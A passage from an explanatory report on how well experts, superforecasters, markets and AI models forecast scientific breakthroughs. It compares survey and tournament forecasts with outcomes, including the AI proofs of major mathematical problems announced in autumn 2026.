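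Organisers can reduce the problem by giving both groups the same evidence, including any specialist's private knowledge, and by asking for reasons as well as numbers. They can also mix in questions whose answers will become known and drop forecasters who do badly on them. But those questions are about the world with AI, so a good record on them is only indirect evidence that a forecaster can estimate what would have happened without it.

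## How far can expert judgement be trusted?

Good rules and scoring encourage forecasters to use what they know, but they may not know very much about AI and science. The LEAP survey that included the Millennium question ran about a year before AI began to prove some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. It recorded the expectations of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks, so most were experts on AI or its effects. At least one mathematician took part, but mathematicians were not a separate group.

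| Forecast | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| The same by 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| The same by 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of new US drugs, 2030 | 5% | 2% to 10% |
| The same in 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% |
| Share of physics papers that engage with AI, 2030 | 25% | 15% to 50% |

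The experts disagreed most about the distant dates. On the Millennium question for 2040, a tenth of them gave a probability of 95% or more, and another tenth gave 10% or less. For 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute reports almost identical medians of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. This agreement is weak support for the figure, because many people in both groups gave answers far from 20%, and both groups relied on much the same public information. On the drug question for 2040, the medians differed more, at 45% for superforecasters, 25% for experts and 15% for the public.

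Panelists who gave the Millennium question a high probability often cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because proofs can be checked. Those who gave low probabilities replied that a contest problem takes an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Many thought a solution would need new concepts, which current AI could not invent. They also relied on the historical record of slow progress and the prize rules, which most of those who gave high probabilities ignored.

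Some panelists with high forecasts for AI-discovered drugs expected one or two very successful products to dominate sales, while several with low forecasts thought that these drugs had done well in the first phase of trials but no better than average in the second. Some of the low forecasts for scientific papers reflected doubts about the measure, because these panelists expected AI to become so common that authors would no longer mention it in abstracts, just as they don't mention using a computer.

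### How much difference did the experts expect AI to make?

LEAP did not ask how likely a solution would be without AI, but the historical record allows a rough comparison. The following illustration starts in September 2025 and assumes that, without AI, mathematicians would keep solving the six remaining problems at the 2000 to 2025 rate of one solution per 153 problem-years.

| Deadline (end of year) | Anyone solves one, at the old rate | Median expert: AI solves or helps to solve one | Hazard ratio if AI helps with every solution | Hazard ratio if AI's solutions are all extra |
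|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 2040 | 45% | 60% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The two hazard ratios are extremes. At one extreme, mathematicians use AI for everything, so it could play a substantial part in every solution, including those they would have found anyway. The experts' forecast then covers all solutions, and AI barely raises the rate before 2030. At the other extreme, people keep solving problems at the old rate and AI's solutions are additional, so the total rate rises by a factor of 2.5. The median expert's forecast is therefore consistent with any effect between these two.

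An expert at the 75th percentile gave 50% for 2030, which implies a factor of 3.3 to 4.3. The most sceptical tenth of experts gave 10% for 2040, far below the 45% for a solution by anyone. They must have expected either that AI would play no substantial part in most solutions or that there would be fewer solutions than the record suggests.

These ratios depend on a base rate estimated from a single solution. If the experts assumed, as Mayland did, that a proof had to wait two years for official recognition, the lower ratios for 2030 and 2040 rise to about 1.7. If they counted the problems' whole history, the base rate would be about 0.17% a year for each problem, and the same forecasts would imply that AI multiplies it by 4 to 6. That rate is probably too low, for the reasons given earlier, but several panelists stressed that some of the problems had been open for more than a century.

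### What specialists and generalists know

In 2025, two well-placed people made opposing public statements about AI and the Millennium problems. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Reporters later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. In June, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said we are "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them. LEAP found that high forecasters often treated Hassabis's statement as strong evidence, while low forecasters mostly dismissed it or did not mention it.

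Hassabis knew about unpublished work at DeepMind, and the president knew how earlier attempts at these problems had failed. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about two months after Hassabis's period ended, so he was nearly right about the date, though the proof came from a different company. Neither man gave a probability, so nobody can score their forecasts, and one success would in any case be weak evidence about the accuracy of Hassabis's other predictions.

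Generalists have to decide which specialists to believe. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that Hassabis's statement was the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% for 2030, twice the median. He had to judge whether the statement was hype. He also considered why he might be wrong, and concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it. These judgements mostly took general forecasting skill, but his forecast depended heavily on a specialist's claim that some other panelists may never have seen.

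A mathematician also needs more than knowledge of mathematics to make such a forecast. In March 2025 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts, papers he judged as good as the best few of 2025. He offered odds of 3 to 1, which make sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. Litt wrote in a February 2026 essay, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, that he now expected to lose.

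To move from 3 to 1 in favour to worse than even, a forecaster needs evidence at least three times as likely if the bet is lost as if it is won. Litt saw that much evidence in eleven months, during which AI changed but the standard of a good paper did not. Forecasters should revise their forecasts as he did, and he did so months before the major proofs of the autumn. His revision also shows how quickly an expert forecast about AI can go out of date.

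### When experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine

COVID-19 vaccine development is a rare case in which researchers recorded specialists' forecasts of a major scientific achievement and could check them within a year. In June and July 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues surveyed 28 specialists with a median of 25 years' experience working with vaccines (*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, 2020). Each gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three milestones. Kish lists the average answers in *McGill-CMU Study* (2020).

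| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 participants reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk in the US or Canada can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| The general public there can get one | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

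All three milestones came before even the experts' average soonest date, the last one only narrowly. Their best guesses for the time from the survey to each milestone were about one and a half to two times the actual wait. The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that the vaccine worked.

The specialists' forecasts were still much better than one based on history alone. The mumps vaccine had taken about four years, so a forecaster who relied on that precedent would have expected a COVID-19 vaccine in 2024. The specialists were off by only months because they knew about the earlier work on coronaviruses and how many candidates were already in trials.

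General forecasters had been more pessimistic than the specialists. On 18 May 2020, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, gave a 51% chance that no vaccine would be widely available before April 2022, according to BloombergQuint's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say*. A week later, its forecast was much more optimistic. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the specialists answered more than a month after the generalists, when more trials were under way.

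For *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (2022), Kane, Moyer and colleagues put the same questions to about 2,000 members of the public in the US and Canada. The public's median dates for a publicly available vaccine were August and September 2021, slightly closer to the truth than the experts' dates. But individual answers were a poor guide, with more than half falling outside the experts' range from soonest to latest.

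*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2022) combined forecasts from vaccine and disease specialists and trained forecasters, who were surveyed each month from June to September 2020. In June and July, their combined median for the first American or European approval was in the spring of 2021, several months too late. They also underestimated how well a vaccine would work. For one based on DNA or RNA, they gave 65% as the most likely efficacy, with a 30% chance of less than 50%. The actual figure was 95%. The trained forecasters scored slightly better than the specialists on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

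One unusually fast success can't show that experts are generally too pessimistic about medicine. Ordinary trials are a better test of whether specialists can tell successes from failures. Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, found that cancer doctors scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. The doctors' averaged forecasts had a Brier score of 0.247, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and a method based only on past success rates scored 0.19. The doctors' knowledge of how treatments work apparently didn't help them predict which ones would succeed.

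### The first results of a forecasting tournament

The best published record of forecasts about AI itself comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 concerned what AI could do. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

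| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so anyone who underestimated those improvements was likely to be wrong four times. This makes the results closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes this set of outcomes about 65 times as likely on the specialists' view as on the superforecasters', but that calculation assumes the four results were independent.

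The specialists were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. The specialists expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured from the air and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and in AI this may have happened to bring them closer to the truth.

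The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well when most things change slowly, but they would fail badly at a sudden break like the one in autumn 2026.

People can learn from these mistakes, though not always quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance, for example, happened about 70% of the time. The superforecasters still underestimated progress.

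For forecasts of breakthroughs, this record gives some reason to raise low estimates of what AI will be able to do in the next few years, especially estimates from people who don't follow AI closely. It is much less useful for forecasts about 2040. In the tournament, there was no significant link between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so the results couldn't show whose long-term views to trust.

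### Forecasters with something to gain

The most ambitious forecasts about AI usually come from people who sell it. The Forecasting Research Institute compared several of these forecasts with its panel's answers. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The median panelist expected much slower progress.

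Such forecasts can help a company raise money and recruit staff, which is a good reason to look for other evidence but not to assume that the forecasts are false. In 2020 American officials, who also had reason to sound hopeful, spoke of a vaccine by early 2021. One of the researchers behind the survey of vaccine experts called many government projections "overly optimistic", but those projections were closer than the experts' dates. Sceptics can have interests too. A mathematician may not want to believe that a machine will soon do the work of a lifetime, and a professor who has publicly dismissed AI has a reputation to protect.

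The Forecasting Research Institute also quotes a statement that Anthropic made to the US government in March 2025. The company expected AI systems to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. This forecast is hard to settle because the prizes usually come many years after the work, and because an AI system could be able to make a discovery without making one.

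If people inside an AI company expect faster progress than outsiders do, there are at least three possible explanations. They may know about unpublished research, their income and daily work may make them hopeful, or people who already expected rapid progress may have been more likely to join. A company could ask its staff for the probabilities of named results within a year and publish their scores, to show whether inside knowledge makes them more accurate.

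LEAP found no sign that people in the AI industry were more optimistic than other experts. Of 408 comparisons between expert groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the result is weak evidence about the employees with the most to gain or the most inside knowledge.

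### Can AI models forecast science better?

AI models are trained on far more papers than any person has read, which might help them forecast discoveries. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Their benchmark, CUSP, has 17,429 questions based on 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026, in fields from biology to AI. Six models had to predict whether a result would appear by a given date, when it would appear and which of several methods would produce it, and to propose a method of their own. Some of the yes/no questions contained altered claims, for which the right answer was "No".

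| Task | Best model's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 52.6% correct | Always answering "No": 57.0% |
| Which of four methods will work? | 79.2% correct | Guessing: 25% |
| Propose a method | 5.0 out of 10 | |
| When will it happen? | Median error of 4 months | Worst model: 26 months |

These figures are for results published after each model's training data ended. The models identified promising methods well but could not predict whether a result would appear. Most of the dates they gave were too late.

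Poor foresight alone can't explain the weak yes/no result. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, also got only about 50% on results published before its training data ended, some of which that data presumably covered. Many of the questions concern very narrow claims, such as the effect of one class of opioid drugs in mice. GPT-5.4 answered "No" to that one on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That reasoning is normally sound, but it fails in a test built from findings that did appear.

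The test also makes late forecasts more likely, because CUSP includes only results that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose a result has a hazard rate of 20% a year from January 2024. A perfect forecaster would give a median date in mid-2027, which would be too late for every such result in the test. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem in a smaller set of questions about events that had not yet happened. In one, they told the models that the record on a test of computer use stood at 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, and every model had still given a later date.

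People did better than GPT-4o, a model from 2024, when both had the same evidence. On yes/no questions about 100 events in AI research, human participants got 73% right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. The events had already happened, though, so some participants may have half-remembered the results, despite being told to skip any events they recognised.

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets a different task, using about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. In the main test, a model received the earlier work that a real paper drew on most heavily and had to write that paper's title and abstract. Another model then rated the similarity on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and a version that could search the earlier literature averaged 5.86. A paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10, while submitting one of the earlier papers scored 4.31. GPT-5's average was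 therefore about a quarter of the way from the score for repeating earlier work to the score for describing the new paper, and GPT-5 had a reading list that no real forecaster would have.

Ajith and colleagues also simulated a year of AI research day by day, adding each day's generated papers to the literature before generating the next day's. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones and grew more alike over the year. Ai2, the institute that led the project, reports in *PreScience* (2026) that highly cited papers were the hardest to predict. This is a serious weakness for forecasting breakthroughs, which are by definition exceptional.

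Other tests give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for up to five ideas that a research community would later pursue. Qwen2.5, an older model, scored above both GPT-4.1 and the newer Qwen3.5. Its ideas were also broader, and so easier to match with some later paper, but the researchers could not tell how much this had raised its score. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports more success with a narrower task, predicting which of two ideas in language processing would do better on a benchmark. Small models trained for this task did at least as well as leading general models.

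All these tests used models weaker than the best ones of December 2026, so they can't settle how well current AI forecasts science. For now, models seem most useful for listing possible methods and finding earlier cases, while people set the probabilities.

### How to ask experts and combine their answers

Five practices follow from this evidence.

1. Collect private estimates first. If a famous mathematician speaks first, the others may move towards that answer, and ten opinions become little more than one. McAndrew and colleagues gave forecasters five days to answer before they could see the group's combined forecast, then five more to revise. Organisers should keep both versions, since the private ones show how much people really disagreed.

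2. Ask for reasons, including how each person understood the question. LEAP's written explanations revealed that some panelists were forecasting different events. They also showed that some relied on Hassabis's statement and others didn't mention it. After the private round, organisers can share such facts with everyone without saying who gave which probability.

3. Include calibration questions that will settle within a year, some about AI and some about the scientific field. A few questions are enough to expose someone who is wildly overconfident, but not to rank good forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, even with 38 questions.

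4. Recruit specialists in the problem, specialists in AI and generalists, and ask each about what they know best. Suppose AI researchers give a 60% chance that models will be able to carry out a certain kind of long argument by 2030. Mathematicians think a theorem would then have a 30% chance of being proved by that date, and 5% otherwise. A generalist can combine these into 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, then check the result against base rates and the resolution criteria. Researchers can misjudge even how much AI speeds up their own work, so their general impressions of its usefulness are not a substitute for this.

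5. Combine the answers with a simple method, and report the spread. In the tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, found that most of the more elaborate methods they tried did better than the simple average or median. But such methods often need information about each forecaster, so the median is a reasonable choice for a new panel.

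Combining forecasts removes individual errors much better than shared ones. Suppose every expert's date is five months too late for a common reason, and each expert also has an individual error with a standard deviation of six months. The typical error (root mean square) is then 7.8 months for one expert, 5.1 for the average of 25 and 5.0 for the average of 250. After the first 25, it would be better to add someone who thinks differently than to add more experts who think alike.

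## Did the forecasts survive the AI proofs of 2026?

In the autumn of 2026, AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so forecasters could check their predictions years earlier than most had expected. Nearly all the recorded forecasts had been too cautious, though at least one of the most cautious may still receive an excellent score.

### Five announcements in eleven weeks

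| Date in 2026 | Who announced it | What it settled | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes: a fluid's equations of motion can break down | Lean |
| 6 October | OpenAI | 372 problems, 63% of them fully | Lean for 42%; mathematicians began reading the rest |
| 26 October | OpenAI | The existence half of the Yang–Mills problem | Computer check, then five outside experts |
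| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude | The Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| 23 November | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | VP ≠ VNP | Lean |

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, and the answer is no. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents, which found a "singularity", where the solution stops being finite. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the computation cost millions of dollars.

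The October results were much cheaper. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the total cost including failures was about $1,000 to $11,000 per problem with a result.

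One October proof concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This means the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis lowers that limit to roughly √x. For x equal to a trillion, ignoring smaller factors, the two limits are about 32 billion and one million. There are only about 38 billion primes below a trillion, so the October limit was very loose at that size. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis.

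Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof shows that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The rest of the Millennium problem, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

VP and VNP are two classes of calculation. The question of whether they differ dates from 1979, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) calls it an algebraic cousin of P versus NP. The proofs imply that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of numbers from a square grid. A short sequence can compute the determinant, which differs from the permanent only in some plus and minus signs.

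### What a computer check leaves to people

A Lean check can still mislead if the formal statement differs from the one mathematicians care about, or if the checking program has a bug. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof had passed four tests:

1. The formal statement was right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
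2. The code, some 17 million lines, compiled without errors for dozens of people.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own proof that they can't accept a false theorem.

Individual mathematicians ran similar checks. On the evening of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026) reached the same result a day later in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

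People had examined the formal statements of other results less closely. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's paper on VP and VNP said this match "was judged only by AI readers".

On 20 November, Aaronson observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several AI results had needed a retraction, but none that had a Lean certificate. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error invalidated an argument in one October manuscript, along with two other manuscripts that relied on it.

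This suggests a better way to write forecasting questions about mathematics. The question can include a formal statement that specialists have already vetted, and specify that it will be settled once several independent checkers accept a proof of that statement. Settling a question about the Riemann hypothesis this way would have taken about a day.

Such a rule would settle whether the theorem is true, but not whether anyone understands why. Rubinstein used AI to draft a 265-page guide to the proof, but it still leaves thirteen intermediate claims unproved in ordinary mathematical language. By 25 November, Anthropic's Luke Sernau and colleagues, also working with Claude, had rewritten the Lean code in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length.

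### Forecasts of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the best single test of the forecasts because people had been predicting for years when it would be solved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that it was also the result most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Commentators therefore did not single it out only after AI had solved it.

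Mowshowitz reports that as recently as July, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that their central estimate was 2035 days before the announcement, and that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. The table converts these and two other forecasts into a chance per year. For illustration, it assumes a constant hazard rate, treats each date as a median and takes 2045 for "the 2040s".

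| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Chance per year | Multiple of the old 0.59% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small Manifold market | February 2026 | About 25% by the end of 2028 | 10% | 17 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | 2040s | 3.6% | 6 |
| Terence Tao | October 2026 | 2050 | 2.9% | 5 |
| Metaculus | Mid-November 2026 | 2035 | 8% | 14 |
| Claude | November 2026 | 0.05% within 40 days | 0.46% | 0.8 |

All the human forecasters expected a proof much sooner than the past record of famous conjectures suggests. Even so, the highest rate implied by their forecasts gave only a 7% chance of a proof between February and 20 November. Metaculus's July estimate gave a 1.3% chance for the remaining four months.

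The Metaculus figures probably exaggerate how surprised the forecasters were. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. For example, suppose 70 of 100 forecasters last answered in July, with dates spread evenly from 2029 to 2063, and the other 30 have just changed their answers to 2028 or earlier. The median is then about 2038, much later than any of the 30 who updated expect. A forecasting site could avoid this by also publishing the median of forecasts made in the past month.

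Out-of-date answers can't explain Tao's forecast of 2050. They also can't explain why someone asked Aaronson, at dinner the night before the announcement, whether a proof was still several years away. Aaronson told them not to be sure of such things any more.

The Manifold market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* came closest, but it deserves little credit. It had hardly any trading, all of it in play money. Its rules cancel all bets if nobody produces a proof, so a trader could never profit by buying "No proof", and the 75% price of that option means little. Of the remaining 25%, about four fifths was on a collaboration between humans and AI, which is how the proof came about. The rules also require peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, so the market may still have no winner.

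Claude's figure comes from an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted. Claude estimated a 0.05% chance that the effort would succeed within 40 days, and wrote that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. A chance of 0.05% in 40 days is 0.46% a year, slightly below the rate at which people settled famous conjectures before AI, so Claude had in effect forecast that AI would make no difference. According to Mowshowitz, its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question itself as evidence, since people rarely ask about such a specific effort unless something has happened.

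The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.05% from one of 0.5% here. The first scores 0.999 and the second 0.990, although the second gave the proof ten times the probability. A logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them clearly, at −7.6 and −5.3, so it is a better choice for events that forecasters consider very unlikely.

### The warnings in August and October

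Forecasters had two strong hints before November. In August, staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, in a statement quoted in Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

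Anthropic may well have been right about the techniques, because the November proof came from a different line of argument. But whether a particular method will work is a separate question from whether a proof will come soon. A model's ability to improve such a bound as a by-product of a failed attempt was evidence about the next attempt's chances, whatever method it used.

OpenAI's result on the zeros in October was a stronger hint. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis. Anyone who held that view should have considered a full proof considerably more likely after the partial result. Metaculus's estimated date did become about a decade earlier between July and November, but many forecasters probably reasoned that a problem open since 1859 would stay open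 a little longer.

They also lacked some of the evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic obtained all these results with internal models that the public couldn't use. According to Alpöge's own timeline, the proof of the generalised hypothesis was complete on 16 November, so for four days the public forecasts were about an event that had already happened.

Since then, forecasters may have overcorrected. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and software, who noticed that prediction markets had raised the chance of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50% within about a week. They also gave a 16% chance of a solution in the 37 days left in 2026. These prices are hard to reconcile if the hazard rate is constant, because a 50% chance over 13 months implies 6% over 37 days, while 16% over 37 days implies about 85% over 13 months. Traders might have believed that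 someone already had an unannounced proof, which would make an early date more likely than a constant rate implies. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

### A poor forecast that may score well

LEAP's Millennium question for 2027 could still resolve "No". The prize rules require a two-year wait, so the Clay Mathematics Institute cannot award a prize for Navier–Stokes before September 2028 or for the Riemann hypothesis before November 2028. VentureBeat reported that the institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as open in late November. The answer for 2027 depends largely on whether the judges require a prize to have been awarded.

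| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score if "No" | Brier score if "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Mayland) | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| 10% (median expert) | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 90% (invented) | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The ranking of the forecasters reverses even though everyone agrees on what AI did. The results table would show the same score for Mayland, who gave 2% because of the prize rules, and for anyone who gave 2% because they thought AI was bad at mathematics.

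The question for 2030 should be a fairer test. If a suitable journal publishes either proof by the end of 2028, the two years can pass before the deadline. A "Yes" would give the median expert's forecast of 20% a score of 0.64 and Mayland's 40% a score of 0.36.

Even if the judges don't require a prize, the two solutions don't count against the experts twice. If 10% by the end of 2027 is treated as a constant rate, the chance of two solutions between September 2025 and November 2026 was about 1 in 700. But an expert could have reached 10% by giving AI a 10% chance of becoming extremely good at mathematics, in which case it would solve several problems at around the same time. For that expert, the autumn's solutions were together a single 10% event. LEAP could have distinguished these views by also asking for the chance that AI would solve two or more problems.

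### Thirty years of mathematics in one release?

The October release allows a rough estimate of how much AI sped up mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that the release contained apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 leading open problems on a list ranked by AI models. At the old rate of 0.59% a year for famous conjectures, 500 problems would yield about three solutions a year. Ninety solutions would have taken 30 years if equally important new problems had replaced the solved ones, or 34 years if the list had shrunk. This illustration depends heavily on its assumptions.

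One weakness is the list of problems. Models may have ranked problems higher if many web pages describe them, and some of these may have been much easier than the Wikipedia conjectures behind the 0.59%. Some of the 90 may also be partial solutions. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of its 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. If the 90 have the same mix, only about 57 are complete.

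| Solutions counted | Old rate per problem | Years of work at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.59% | 30 |
| 57 complete ones | 0.59% | 19 |
| 57 complete ones | 1% (Hisano and Sornette's conjectures) | 11 |
| 57 complete ones | 2.5% (ideas behind ordinary papers) | 4.6 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since a list of leading problems must include many that people had failed to solve for decades. A range of 10 to 30 years seems reasonable.

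Errors have made little difference so far. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Even if a tenth of the results without a Lean proof turned out to be wrong, the number of complete solutions would fall only from 57 to about 54.

The 3,600 or so problems on which OpenAI reported no result don't change the estimate either, because the estimate only compares solutions with other solutions. They do matter for forecasting a particular problem, since the model succeeded at least partly on only 9% of those it tried. If all 500 leading problems were among the 4,000, it succeeded on 18% of them and on 8% of the rest. We would expect the opposite if the leading problems were also the hardest. The ranking may reflect fame more than difficulty, or OpenAI may have put more effort into the famous problems,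 as it did for the zeros of the zeta function. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, so the rate evidently varies a lot with the choice of problems.

The most serious objection is that easier problems get solved first, so the next release may not contain another thirty years' worth of solutions. About 410 of the 500 problems were left, and at the old rate people would settle two or three of those in a year. If AI settles 24 of them by October 2027, the hazard ratio for the harder problems is about 10. If it settles only two or three, the October 2026 gain was a one-time result of solving the easier problems. The Riemann hypothesis was settled within six weeks, which is early evidence against that explanation, but from only one problem.

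A hazard ratio for the Millennium problems poses a different difficulty because it depends on when we start counting. Before AI, people solved one problem in 153 problem-years. AI then solved two, not counting the half-solved Yang–Mills problem.

| Start of the count | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2026, just before the Navier–Stokes announcement | about 300 |
| 1 January 2026 | 58 |
| 1 September 2025, during the LEAP survey | 42 |
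| 30 November 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 13 |

The count in the top row ends on the day of the Riemann announcement, and the others end on 5 December 2026. Starting and ending the count at the successes themselves greatly inflates the ratio. The LEAP date is the most defensible because FRI had asked its question by then, without knowing what would happen. But with only two solutions, the 95% interval around 42 runs from about 5 to 150, even before allowing for doubts about the old rate.

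### What the human mathematicians contributed

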